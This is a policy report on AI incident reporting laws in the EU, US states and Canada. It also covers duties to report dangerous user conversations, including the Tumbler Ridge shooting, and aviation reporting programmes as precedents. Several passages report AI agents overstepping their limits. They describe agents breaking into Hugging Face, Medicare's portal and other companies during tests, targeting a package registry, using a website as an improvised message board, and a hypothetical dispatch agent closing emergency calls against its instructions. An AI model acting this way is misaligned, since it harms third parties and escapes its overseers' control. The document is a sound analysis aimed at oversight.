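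According to Hoefer, the task force soon put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a reporting process. The next day, NIST, the NSA and CISA published their voluntary practices for control incidents. Three of the ten practices concern reporting: coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though deployers may use them too. The agencies also advise companies to give outsiders a way to report incidents to them.

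Hoefer adds that the document provides channels for reporting near misses and recommends that companies keep tamper-resistant logs, analyse root causes and write after-action reports. Companies are not obliged to do this, but one that did it all would already have most of the information needed for a database record.

Changes since then have encouraged reporting more than they have required it. On 12 November the task force discussed how to get operators of critical infrastructure to describe attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) noted that the federal law on sharing cyber threat information was then due to expire in December. A presidential memo that month added no duty to report, but it gave agencies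 12 months to encourage voluntary reports of cyber threats by easing companies' liability, according to Stan (2026), in *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months*.

The state laws may also not last in their present form. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed that Congress write the three states' laws into federal law and stop states from having their own (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). A single federal duty would spare companies from filing several overlapping reports, but if Congress copied the states' definition, it would also copy their high threshold.

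### One incident under every rule

Suppose an ambulance service uses an agent to sort emergency calls. A software company built the agent on a large provider's frontier model. The agent violates its instructions by closing several open calls as duplicates, and one caller dies while waiting for help. The model's provider finds the transcript and learns of the death at 9:00 on Monday 3 April 2028, when all the laws above are due to be in force. The table assumes that each law covers the companies involved. The last column covers the same case, except that a dispatcher notices within two minutes and reopens the calls, and nobody is hurt.

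| Rule | The caller dies | The dispatcher reopens the calls in time |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 55 and the Code | The model's provider reports to the AI Office by 13 April | Probably no report |
| EU, Article 73 | The software company reports to the national authority within ten days of learning of the death | No report |
| California | The model's provider reports by 18 April if this counts as loss of control, or within 24 hours if the agent still endangers callers | No report |
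| New York and Illinois | The model's provider reports by 9:00 on 6 April, on the same condition | No report |
| Voluntary federal practices | Tell the ambulance service and the government, and publish an account | The same, because this is still a control incident |
| White House demand | Immediately | Immediately, if this counts as an incident |

The agent made the same mistake in both versions, and the transcripts might be identical. But the four laws in the table would probably require a report only if the caller dies, and the two federal measures that cover the harmless version have no legal force.

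A provider might not know from its logs whether an incident harmed anyone. If an agent closes calls to an ambulance service, for example, the logs show that it closed them, but the ambulance service knows what happened to the callers. The EU's AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to tell the provider about serious incidents. In other cases, the provider has to rely on its contracts with deployers or ask them.

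After the death, the provider would report separately to the AI Office, three states and a federal agency, while the software company would report to a national authority. To meet the shortest deadline, the provider would probably write one factual account within 72 hours and adapt it for the other recipients. The same account could be the basis of a public record.

### What companies reported in four cases

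OpenAI was the most open about the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, which began in an internal test of its models. Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing* records that it publicly disclosed "an unprecedented cyber incident". It also notified the AI Office, published a technical report on 26 August and let METR investigate. California received no mandatory report, because officials there said the incident fell below the state's threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara. (GovAI is a research organisation that studies AI governance.)

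In September, independent security researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, in May. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm that they had tried to exploit security flaws. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew about the case and was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal incident report, according to Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI had also not reported an episode in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised message board.

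Euractiv infers that OpenAI may read the EU reporting duty fairly narrowly and report only the worst of its known incidents. That is plausible, but the two unreported cases do not show that OpenAI broke the law. If the agents only read public pages on RubyGems, it is hard to identify a serious harm. Much depends on OpenAI's own account, because it has the transcripts that could establish what its agents attempted and it first decides whether the event was serious enough to report.

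In Australia, one of OpenAI's agents breached the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the government, and then sent an email to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before completing its internal investigation. The EU allows an incomplete first report so that the recipient learns early that something happened to its system, even if nobody can yet explain why.

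Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test run by an outside laboratory. The public learned of this almost two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked Google for comment. This delay can't be compared with the month OpenAI took to tell the Australian government, because a company can inform a victim or a regulator well before it publishes anything.

Older reporting laws would not have caught most of these cases either. The EU's data protection law, for example, requires companies to notify their regulator of personal data breaches, usually within 72 hours, but Fischer and Presta note that most of the reported attacks by agents exposed no personal data. They also find that no breakout so far has clearly met the definition that the three US states share.

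### Whether EU law required the Hugging Face report

OpenAI notified the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Part of the dispute is about severity. Fischer and Presta argue that the attack may not qualify as a serious incident, because it caused no death or injury, disrupted no critical infrastructure, infringed no fundamental rights and did no serious harm to property. Several of these terms are vague. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports broad criticism from industry that the definition of a serious incident is too unclear to support a reporting system.

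Bastians and Herbosch (2026), however, argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable, although they warn that future ones may not be. The Commission's guidance on general-purpose models counts serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. That guidance is not binding, but the Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, also lists such breaches and sets a five-day deadline for reporting them. A company that has promised to report serious breaches has a weak case for arguing that an attack on another company's servers falls outside the duty to report.

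The harder problem is that the attack happened in a test. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese business news site, argues that the Act does not require companies to report incidents involving a model still in testing, however much damage the model does. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Act also defines a "provider" as a company that places a model on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time.

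The exclusion is a more serious obstacle than the argument about severity. Supporters of a wider reading can cite the Act's preamble, which expects developers of systemic-risk models to manage risks over the model's entire lifecycle, but a preamble cannot override the articles of a law. The exclusion would matter less if one of the models in an incident was already on sale. Until a court or an amendment settles the matter, reports about unreleased models will depend partly on whether companies are willing to send them.

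The AI Office has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the Commission as investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. The formal step it reports is a set of requests for information. According to Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, the AI Office sent these requests after it judged the documents that both companies had provided voluntarily to be insufficient.

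The AI Office uses requests for information to gather evidence, and it has not found that either company broke the law. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. Huxiu puts the number at more than 30. The requests cover security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Companies can be fined for incorrect or misleading answers, so the AI Office may learn more from the replies than it did from the voluntary documents, although the public may not see the replies.

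### What happens to a filed report

A report under California's law need only give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the event involved internal use of the model. The law is the most explicit about what happens next. The state may pass the report to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government. The report is exempt from the state's public records law, so journalists and researchers have no right to a copy. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of anonymised and aggregated information from the reports.

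Such a summary may contain very little. Only a few companies develop frontier models, so if the office received three reports in a year, almost any detail about a model or an injury could reveal which company had filed one. The office might publish little more than the number of reports. Since no breakout has clearly met the threshold, the first summary could contain no incidents. New York has set up an office in its Department of Financial Services that is also to publish annual reports.

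The EU does not provide even an annual summary of this kind for incident reports. The AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information that companies give them, and it creates no public register of incidents. According to GovAI, the EU rules also do not require an independent investigation or require developers to share lessons with the rest of the industry. The European Commission says Article 73 is meant to provide early warning and accountability. An authority can pursue both without publishing a report, but another developer whose system has the same fault would not receive the warning unless the authority passed it on.

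US freedom-of-information law lets federal agencies withhold confidential business information. The White House task force told Anthropic that it expected "immediate and full transparency to the entities involved and the public", but did not say where or in what form a company should publish.

There are good reasons for some of this secrecy, since a report may describe an unrepaired flaw or name a victim. Hoefer also points out that a candid account of what engineers knew, and when, could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. (A later section discusses whether legal protection would solve this.) Even so, the laws severely limit what a public database can include, because under them most incidents never reach a regulator and most of those that do are not made public.

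The thresholds would probably exclude most of the invented cases used earlier to compare definitions, including the benefit deadline that misled 4,000 people. No law clearly required a report of the false homicide tip or the 20 visa applications, although the White House now demands reports of similar events. Six authorities would receive reports of the death in the ambulance example, but the public might see it only as one case in an annual total.

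Confidentiality binds the authorities that receive a report, but it does not generally stop the company from publishing the same facts, as OpenAI did with Hugging Face. A company could therefore file its report and send the database a de-identified version with the dangerous details removed. The database could also ask each authority for a few non-secret figures, such as the number of reports received and investigations opened. If California counted five reports and the database held two matching records, readers would at least know that three were missing.

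### Proposals to widen the duty

GovAI wants regulators to receive far more information than they do now. Three of its proposals concern the gaps described above. It would extend mandatory reporting to near misses, extend it to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use, and have the law specify which data developers must preserve.

Under the first proposal, the ambulance agent's failure would lead to a report whether or not the dispatcher intervened. The second would make the Hugging Face attack reportable even if OpenAI had not released the models. US state lawmakers have already moved partway in this direction. California's report form includes a question about internal use. Huxiu notes that Illinois's law lists development among its triggers, but adds that the main disclosure duties in the state laws still depend on deployment.

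The proposal on data may matter most for a database built from logs. The RubyGems researchers published their account about four months after the events. If the agents had belonged to a customer whose provider deleted logs after 30 days, nobody could have checked the claim. The AI Act will require companies to keep the automatic logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, but that duty has also been postponed. The Code of Practice asks signatories to keep their incident documentation for at least five years, but that helps only after somebody has noticed the incident.

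GovAI also calls for more reliable ways to tell whose agent did something. The victim of an attack may see strange traffic on its servers without knowing which company to ask. With a dependable identifier, the victim could contact the provider, which could look for the matching transcript. This would add cases that searches of the provider's logs had missed. GovAI's remaining proposals are independent investigations of serious cases, follow-up on whether companies fixed the failure, and pilots of legal protection for early, candid reports.

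The main objection is the burden on companies and regulators. The safety organisation Apollo Research compares the problem to a company's own handling of cyberattacks. A definition of an incident that is too narrow makes the company miss real attacks, one that is too wide creates unnecessary work, and one that is too complicated leaves staff deciding whether an event counts while the attacker continues. Apollo Research proposes notifying the government within 24 hours, but only of incidents that threaten national security. The Commission prefers to focus on serious incidents for a similar reason.

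The burden depends a good deal on the form of the reports. Suppose ten developers each find 200 near misses a month, and an official needs two hours to read and assess each report. The reports would take 4,000 hours a month, or about 27 full-time staff. If each developer instead grouped its near misses into 20 recurring failures, with a count and one worked example for each, the total would fall to 400 hours, which three people could handle. The developers would also save time, because they would write 200 reports in total instead of 2,000.

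Near misses don't need a 72-hour deadline unless the danger continues. Reporting them in monthly batches would give reviewers time to group cases properly and keep routine reports from delaying urgent ones. A company that had not yet stopped the agent would still report immediately.

A wider reporting duty could even save companies some work. Under the current laws, a company has to decide within days whether an event crossed a threshold that its lawyers may find unclear, often without knowing what happened to the people involved. If events on both sides of the threshold were reportable, the company could send the facts first and classify the event later.

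## Acting when a log shows a person in danger

The reporting laws in the previous section concern failures of AI systems. A search of the logs also finds users who say they want to kill someone, users who are thinking about suicide, and sexual images of children. Even if the system behaved well in all of these conversations, the company has to decide whether to tell somebody about the user or the victim.

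A database makes that decision harder to avoid. Once a reviewer has read a conversation and labelled it a threat of violence, the company knows about the threat, and a dated entry proves it. Courts and regulators can ask what the company did next. A company could protect itself by searching fewer logs, but that would not help the person in danger.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a staff member at a local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police, as Turki (2026) reports in *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*.

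O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the company's decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system flagged the account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police. They banned her but did not refer her, because they "did not identify credible and imminent planning". Her messages referred to gun violence, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by The Logic. OpenAI contacted the RCMP, Canada's national police force, only after the shooting.

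Accounts differ on how OpenAI reached its decision. The company told CP24 (2026) that staff had considered a referral and concluded that the conversations did not warrant one. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026), British Columbia alleges in a lawsuit that safety staff recommended contacting the police and that the company's leaders did not act on the warning.

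On either account, the detection system flagged the right person and people read what she had written. A better classifier would not have led the company to report her, because that decision depended on its threshold for a referral. Whether a report would have prevented the attack is less clear, since the police would have needed grounds to act about eight months earlier.

The ban also achieved less than it seemed to. After the attacker's name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account. Banned users learn that the company has noticed them, and if they return under another name, the company has to find them again.

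### Changes at OpenAI and the lawsuits

O’Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible, because a user might not discuss "the target, means, and timing" of planned violence. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025. The company also promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds its automated systems use.

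The letter, dated 26 February, describes the work with experts as happening "several months ago", so at least part of the change seems to have come before the shooting. It is unclear whether OpenAI ever applied the looser criteria to accounts it had already banned. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that in March the AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked the company to go back through every message it had flagged in the past year and reassess whether to refer it to the RCMP. Any provider that lowers its threshold should recheck its past flags without being asked, starting with the most recent.

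In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". More than 30 victims' families and survivors have since sued the company in California. The province filed its own suit there on 21 September, seeking its recovery costs and a court order requiring OpenAI to change how it handles conversations that could lead to violence.

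Four days later, The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI* (2026) reported that the province's attorney general had asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code to hold AI companies accountable. In October, OpenAI challenged an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the shooting, according to a later Canadian Press report.

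### What Canada's Bill C-34 would require

The federal government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, in June. It would cover large chatbot services as well as social media, with fines of up to 5% of global revenue or $20 million, whichever is greater, according to the law firm Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026). Two provisions in the text published by the Parliament of Canada bear directly on cases like Tumbler Ridge:

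- Section 51 applies when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to kill or seriously injure someone. The chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service where they can reach a human being.
- Section 58 requires companies to tell a new regulator what criteria they use, "if any", to decide whether to notify the police. They must also report how many notifications they made, to which agencies and in what circumstances.

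The words "if any" matter because the bill's duties for chatbots do not oblige a company to call the police or even to have criteria for doing so. If the bill had been law in June 2025, OpenAI could have made the same decision, but the regulator would have known the rule behind it. The bill would also let employees raise concerns with the regulator confidentially, which might help staff who disagree with a decision not to report.

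The number of notifications would be useful in itself. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests from governments for user data in the first half of 2026, but that figure doesn't show how often the company warns the police on its own initiative.

The bill may still change. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported on 5 December that a parliamentary committee had one day of public testimony left and would turn to amendments in the new year. Torys expects a long wait after the bill passes while the government sets up the regulator and consults on detailed rules.

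### When the user is suicidal

Companies usually treat suicide differently from violence against others, partly because the person at risk is the one using the chatbot. In August 2025 OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes police referrals only for an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. ChatGPT gives users in distress details of local crisis services, encourages them to contact people they trust and, in the most serious cases, tells them to seek emergency help.

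If a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, OpenAI may also notify the parent when its systems and human reviewers find possible signs of acute distress. The notice contains only the information needed to keep the teenager safe, and the parent can't read the conversations. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced a similar option for adults, who would choose a trusted contact in advance.

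Alerting a trusted contact avoids some of the harm that a police visit can do, and the user has agreed to it. But the people in most danger may have nobody to name, and a teenager's parent may be the cause of the distress. Alerting a contact or a parent is also too slow if someone has already taken an overdose. That person needs an ambulance, and the company may not know where to send it.

Since January 2026, California's SB 243 has legally required part of this practice for companion chatbots, systems that can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. Operators must have a protocol for keeping the chatbot from producing content that encourages suicide or self-harm and for referring users at risk to a crisis service. People harmed by a violation can sue.

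As enacted, SB 243 also requires operators to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, starting on 1 July 2027. They must state how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year and describe their protocols, without including personal information about users. The office then publishes the data.

A "referral" here is a message to the user, such as a helpline number, and doesn't mean that anyone contacted a crisis service for them. The count doesn't show whether the message helped or what the chatbot wrote next. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. If a company counted each of those messages as a referral, one death could add over 100 to a figure that looks like evidence of safety.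 A log-based database could complement the state's figures with cases in which a chatbot should have referred a user and didn't, or did so and then made things worse.

### Sexual abuse of children

US law is much firmer on child sexual abuse material. It requires online providers to report apparent material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) as soon as reasonably possible after they learn of it. They must also preserve the reported material for a year. The law does not require them to search for such material, but they must report any they find while searching logs for the database.

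The reports go to NCMEC's CyberTipline. According to OpenAI's report for the first half of 2025, they may identify the user and the child and include the illegal content, and NCMEC reviews them and passes them to the police. OpenAI filed 75,027 reports in that period and 126,597 in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. The number of offenders can't be read from these figures, because a company may file several reports about one user or one image, and later additions to a report count separately. The rise could reflect more abuse, more users or better detection.

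Many reports lack the details investigators need. *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues at Stanford University, 2024) found that police were overwhelmed by reports and struggled to tell which ones would lead to a child in danger, partly because platforms left out important details. The AI industry has added to the problem. In January 2026 Bloomberg reported that NCMEC had received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025, most of them from Amazon, which had found child sexual abuse material in data it collected for training models. NCMEC could not act on Amazon's reports because Amazon did not say where the material came from.

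A report about planned violence needs even more context to be useful than a report about an illegal image, because it depends on a prediction rather than on something that already exists. If a law required many such reports without specifying what they should contain, the police could face the same backlog with weaker evidence.

### The case for a low threshold

The strongest reason to report early is that the police can check things a company can't. They may know that the user owns a gun or has threatened someone before, and that information may change how serious a vague message looks. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, told paNOW that the police should investigate real concerns about people's safety even when a threat is not imminent. She also asked how to write a reporting law without opening "the floodgates" to every possible suspicion. In the Lethbridge Herald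 (2026), she predicted that a legal minimum would probably not differ much from the policy OpenAI already had.

Therapists offer a precedent. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a woman, and later killed her. California's highest court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect someone whom a patient seriously threatens. Under current state law, therapists can be liable only if the patient threatened a reasonably identifiable victim.

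The comparison between therapists and AI companies has limits. The court relied on the special relationship between therapist and patient, and a therapist can ask what the patient meant. An AI company holds messages from hundreds of millions of strangers, many of whom are writing fiction or venting. The therapists' rule would also not apply to a user who describes a school shooting without naming a school, which is one of the cases OpenAI's more flexible criteria are supposed to cover.

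### The case against

OpenAI justified its caution by saying that "over-enforcement" could harm young people, for example if police arrived unannounced at their door. Owen and Hayes (2026), in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, consider this concern "not entirely unreasonable" but argue that a company should not settle the matter alone. They want a regulator to oversee the thresholds. They also object to centring the law on police reports, because a report is a last resort and does not improve the chatbot's design.

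Mistaken reports would harm some people more than others. A person with psychosis may describe violent delusions without intending to act on them, and meeting armed police can be dangerous for someone in that state. Classifiers may also misread some groups more often than others. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) found that models were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Current models may do better, but a provider should compare its false alarm rates across dialects and languages before it sends any reports to the police.

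Monitoring and reporting conversations can also affect what people are willing to write. Geist (2026) argues in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI Chatbots* that a conversation with a chatbot resembles a private message or a search query and deserves similar protection. He recalls that when Canada's government proposed monitoring and rapid police reports for social media in 2021, critics warned of over-reporting and surveillance of lawful speech. He instead proposes a law requiring companies to disclose their safety policies and how they enforce them.

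A duty to warn could make people less safe if those with violent thoughts stopped revealing them. *Doing Their Duty* (Edwards, 2014) compares US states with different rules for therapists and estimates that a mandatory duty to warn increased homicides by 5%. Patients may have confided less, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. This is one study of a different setting, and the states may have differed in ways it did not capture, but it is a reason not to assume that more warnings would reduce deaths.

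### What human review changes

Suppose 100 users of a chatbot are preparing to hurt someone. An automated filter flags 4,000 people, including 80 of the 100, so its precision (the share of flags that are correct) is 2%. If the company sent every flag to the police, 98% of the referrals would concern people who posed no threat.

The table compares two kinds of human review. Strict reviewers would keep 90% of the real threats and dismiss 95% of the false alarms. Lenient reviewers would keep 98% of the real threats but dismiss only 80% of the false alarms.

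| Who goes to the police | Real threats | People who pose no threat | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone the filter flags | 80 | 3,920 | 2% |
| Those who remain after strict review | 72 | 196 | 27% |
| Those who remain after lenient review | 78 | 784 | 9% |

Strict review keeps 3,724 people from being mistakenly referred but discards eight real threats. Lenient review catches six of those eight but adds 588 mistaken referrals, or about 98 for each additional threat caught. Neither identifies the 20 people the filter missed.

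Two people could accept all these numbers and still disagree about the threshold, because it depends on what a mistaken referral does to someone. A chance to prevent a killing may justify 98 mistaken referrals if each leads to a short conversation with a trained crisis worker, but probably not if each sends armed officers to a frightened teenager's home. A gentler response would therefore do as much to justify a lower threshold as a more accurate classifier would.

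The error rates in this example are invented, and real ones are hard to measure. A company rarely learns what the police found, and a successful intervention may look like a false alarm because no attack follows. A regulator could ask the police to report the outcome of each referral and publish totals. Without this data, a company can lower its threshold for referrals after a tragedy and raise it after a scandal about wrongful police visits, with little evidence for either change.

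A reasonable starting point is to refer a user to the police when a trained reviewer finds a serious threat to an identifiable person or place, or signs of preparation for violence, even if the user gives no date. Reviewers would send vaguer cases to specialists, who could look at earlier conversations before deciding. This would catch some threats that a test of imminence misses, without reporting every violent fantasy.

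### Why a public database cannot respond

The editors of a public database that receives de-identified records can't help a person in danger, because they don't know who the user is. A record with enough detail to find the person would have failed de-identification. Records also arrive too late. If a user threatens to attack a colleague on Friday and the record takes three weeks to prepare, the editors will read about the threat after the attack. Group summaries don't identify users either, so a researcher can learn from them that some users are planning violence but not which ones.

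The provider must therefore deal with urgent cases before any record leaves the company:

1. Whoever reads a transcript first asks whether anyone may be in danger now. Only then do they grade or label it.
2. If the answer is yes or unclear, they send the full transcript to an urgent-response team that works day and night and can see the user's account details.
3. The team decides whether to contact the police, an ambulance or a trusted contact, and writes down its reasons. If a reviewer recommended a referral and the team disagrees, a second senior person decides.
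4. The company preserves the evidence and files any report the law requires.
5. Once the urgent work is over, the company de-identifies the case and sends the record to the database.

Editors may still notice a danger that the provider overlooked. They can't contact the user, but they can send the provider the record's reference number so that it can find the transcript and reconsider. This works only if the provider still has the transcript and someone there answers quickly, so the database needs an emergency contact at each contributing provider.

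The published record may also have to omit the response to the danger. Bill C-34 would bar companies from publishing the circumstances of a police notification or giving them to outside researchers, and a record published too early could warn a suspect. The editors could hold back the whole record until an investigation ends, or publish an account of the system's failure that leaves out the response.

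Some of the most serious cases won't qualify for the database. If ChatGPT refused everything the Tumbler Ridge attacker asked for, her conversations contain no harmful output, so the admission rule proposed earlier would exclude them. The database would then have no record of the decision not to call the police. Providers should publish separate yearly figures for these decisions, including how many cases reached the urgent-response team, how many it referred and how many it reopened after a change in the criteria.

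## Who runs the database and why companies would contribute

A company that sends the database a candid record bears most of the burden, while others get most of the benefit. Its rivals learn to avoid the same fault and can use the record to disparage its product. Hoefer is concerned that plaintiffs and prosecutors could use a company's own account against it. A searchable public database adds to that concern because a lawyer could find every earlier record of the same fault in minutes.

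AI companies can usually keep incidents private legally. According to Merken and Scarcella's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (2026), no broad US rule requires developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Companies also save money by not looking for incidents, since searches are expensive, as The Next Web notes of Anthropic's search in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

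### What listed companies tell their investors

Companies on US stock exchanges must tell investors about important events, so their filings are one place to look for disclosures of AI incidents. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, took 1,389 incidents from the AI Incident Database (AIID), dated 2019 to 2026, and matched 307 of them to 21 listed companies. For each matched incident, they searched the annual, quarterly and current reports that the company filed in the following 12 months.

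| What the filings contained | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about that kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Even the general language was often only loosely relevant. It covered both the type of technology and the type of harm in 84 of the 278 cases, and only one of them in the rest.

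The few incidents that did appear had mostly cost a lot of money or led to legal proceedings. Zillow reported a loss of about $304 million when it closed its business of buying homes at prices set by an algorithm, and General Motors reported $478 million for restructuring its robotaxi company, Cruise. The 57 incidents in which generative AI made an error, which are the most like those a search of chat logs would find, appeared only as general risk language, if at all.

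The companies were not necessarily hiding anything, since all 307 incidents were already public and many were probably too small to matter to an investor, which is roughly the legal test for disclosure. Chincholikar and Chawla did not search company blogs or press releases, where some of the incidents may have appeared. Their search of the filings seems sound. They read every relevant filing for 40 of the incidents they had classed as undisclosed and found no missed disclosures, although a sample of 40 cannot rule out a miss rate of up to about 7%. The result mainly shows that financial reporting cannot replace incident reporting, because most AI incidents never noticeably affect a company's accounts.

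The study also excluded 243 incidents because the companies involved were private. Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, so a future version could include it.

### Companies that publish anyway

Some companies publish incidents without being legally required to. In September 2026 Anthropic promised a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour, "with clear criteria for what we report and when we report it". Its October report on the false homicide tip and similar cases was part of an effort to publish more often than its existing documents, which appear with each new model or every three to six months. According to The Next Web, OpenAI asked Congress to require companies to report promptly, in writing, any model that gets around security controls. Researchers then alleged that OpenAI's own agents had used at least ten sites that the company had not disclosed.

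Anthropic's promise is good evidence that a large provider will publish embarrassing material voluntarily. But a company that sets its own criteria can also change them, and readers cannot see which cases it left out for not meeting them. Openness also had drawbacks for Anthropic, because the October report drew criticism from the Philadelphia police and prompted the White House's demand for immediate disclosure. A rival that had never searched its test transcripts would have avoided the criticism.

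Companies share more with each other than with the public. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry body whose members include the largest developers, runs a channel for sharing information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. FMF's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) states that the FMF takes no part in mandatory incident reporting, and warns governments against designing sharing schemes that accidentally create a duty to report. The FMF has an interest in that advice, but the problem is real. If a note to another company could start a legal deadline for reporting, lawyers would want to read every note before it was sent.

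### Confidential reports in aviation

Airlines had a similar problem. In October 1974, a United Airlines crew narrowly avoided high ground while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, and the airline shared the lesson only with its own staff. Six weeks later, TWA flight 514 flew into a mountain on the same approach, killing all 92 people on board.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a voluntary reporting programme within months. It soon decided that people would report more freely to somebody who could not punish them, and the space agency NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since 1976. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how it works:

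1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or anyone else involved sends NASA an account of an unsafe event or situation.
2. Two analysts screen the report within five working days. They combine reports about the same event and may phone the reporter with questions.
3. NASA sends back the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name, as proof of filing, and keeps no copy.
4. Analysts code the reports that merit further study and add them to a public database without identifying details. NASA then destroys the originals.
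5. If a report reveals a continuing hazard, NASA alerts an organisation that can fix it.

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out two legal protections. The FAA will not ask NASA for a report or use one to punish anybody. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it imposes no fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The pilot must also have reported the event to NASA within ten days, and the FAA must not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached.

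NASA received about 400 reports a month through the system in its early years and 8,841 a month in 2023. *CALLBACK*, the programme's newsletter, now gives figures of over 10,000 a month and more than 2.3 million in total. According to the FAA, there has been no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management.

These numbers count reports, so they don't measure how dangerous flying is. The annual total fell by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, but this doesn't mean that flying became 39% safer. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* states that NASA does not verify the reports. NASA also has no power to order repairs.

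ASRS is hard to copy mainly because it protects individuals, whose licences are at risk. AI engineers have no licence to lose, and their employers worry most about lawsuits, which the FAA's waiver does not affect. NASA also destroys the original evidence, while AI investigators would need the transcript. A system like ASRS would suit employees better than companies. An engineer who believed that a manager had wrongly dismissed an incident could report it confidentially to the database's host, which could then ask the company for the transcript.

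The FAA has other programmes for companies. Airlines and repair stations can disclose their own violations along with a plan to correct them, and more than 500 aviation organisations have joined the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), which collects reports from their employees, according to Air Facts Journal. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP)* (2003) protects information the agency receives through the programme from public disclosure. A public AI database could not withhold everything, but it could protect the full reports in the same way and publish only the records.

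### Pooled data from ordinary flights

The closest precedent for a log-based database is Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA), an aviation programme that doesn't depend on anyone deciding to report. Airlines download recorder data from routine flights, and software flags events such as descending too fast near the ground. Because the data also covers uneventful flights, an airline can calculate how often an event occurs. If 300 of 100,000 landings began with an unstable approach, the rate is 3 per 1,000, and the airline can check whether new training lowers it.

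Pilots accepted this monitoring because of two protections. At most airlines, only a "gatekeeper", usually a pilot from the union, can link a flight to its crew. Federal rules bar the FAA from using data from an approved programme to punish the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

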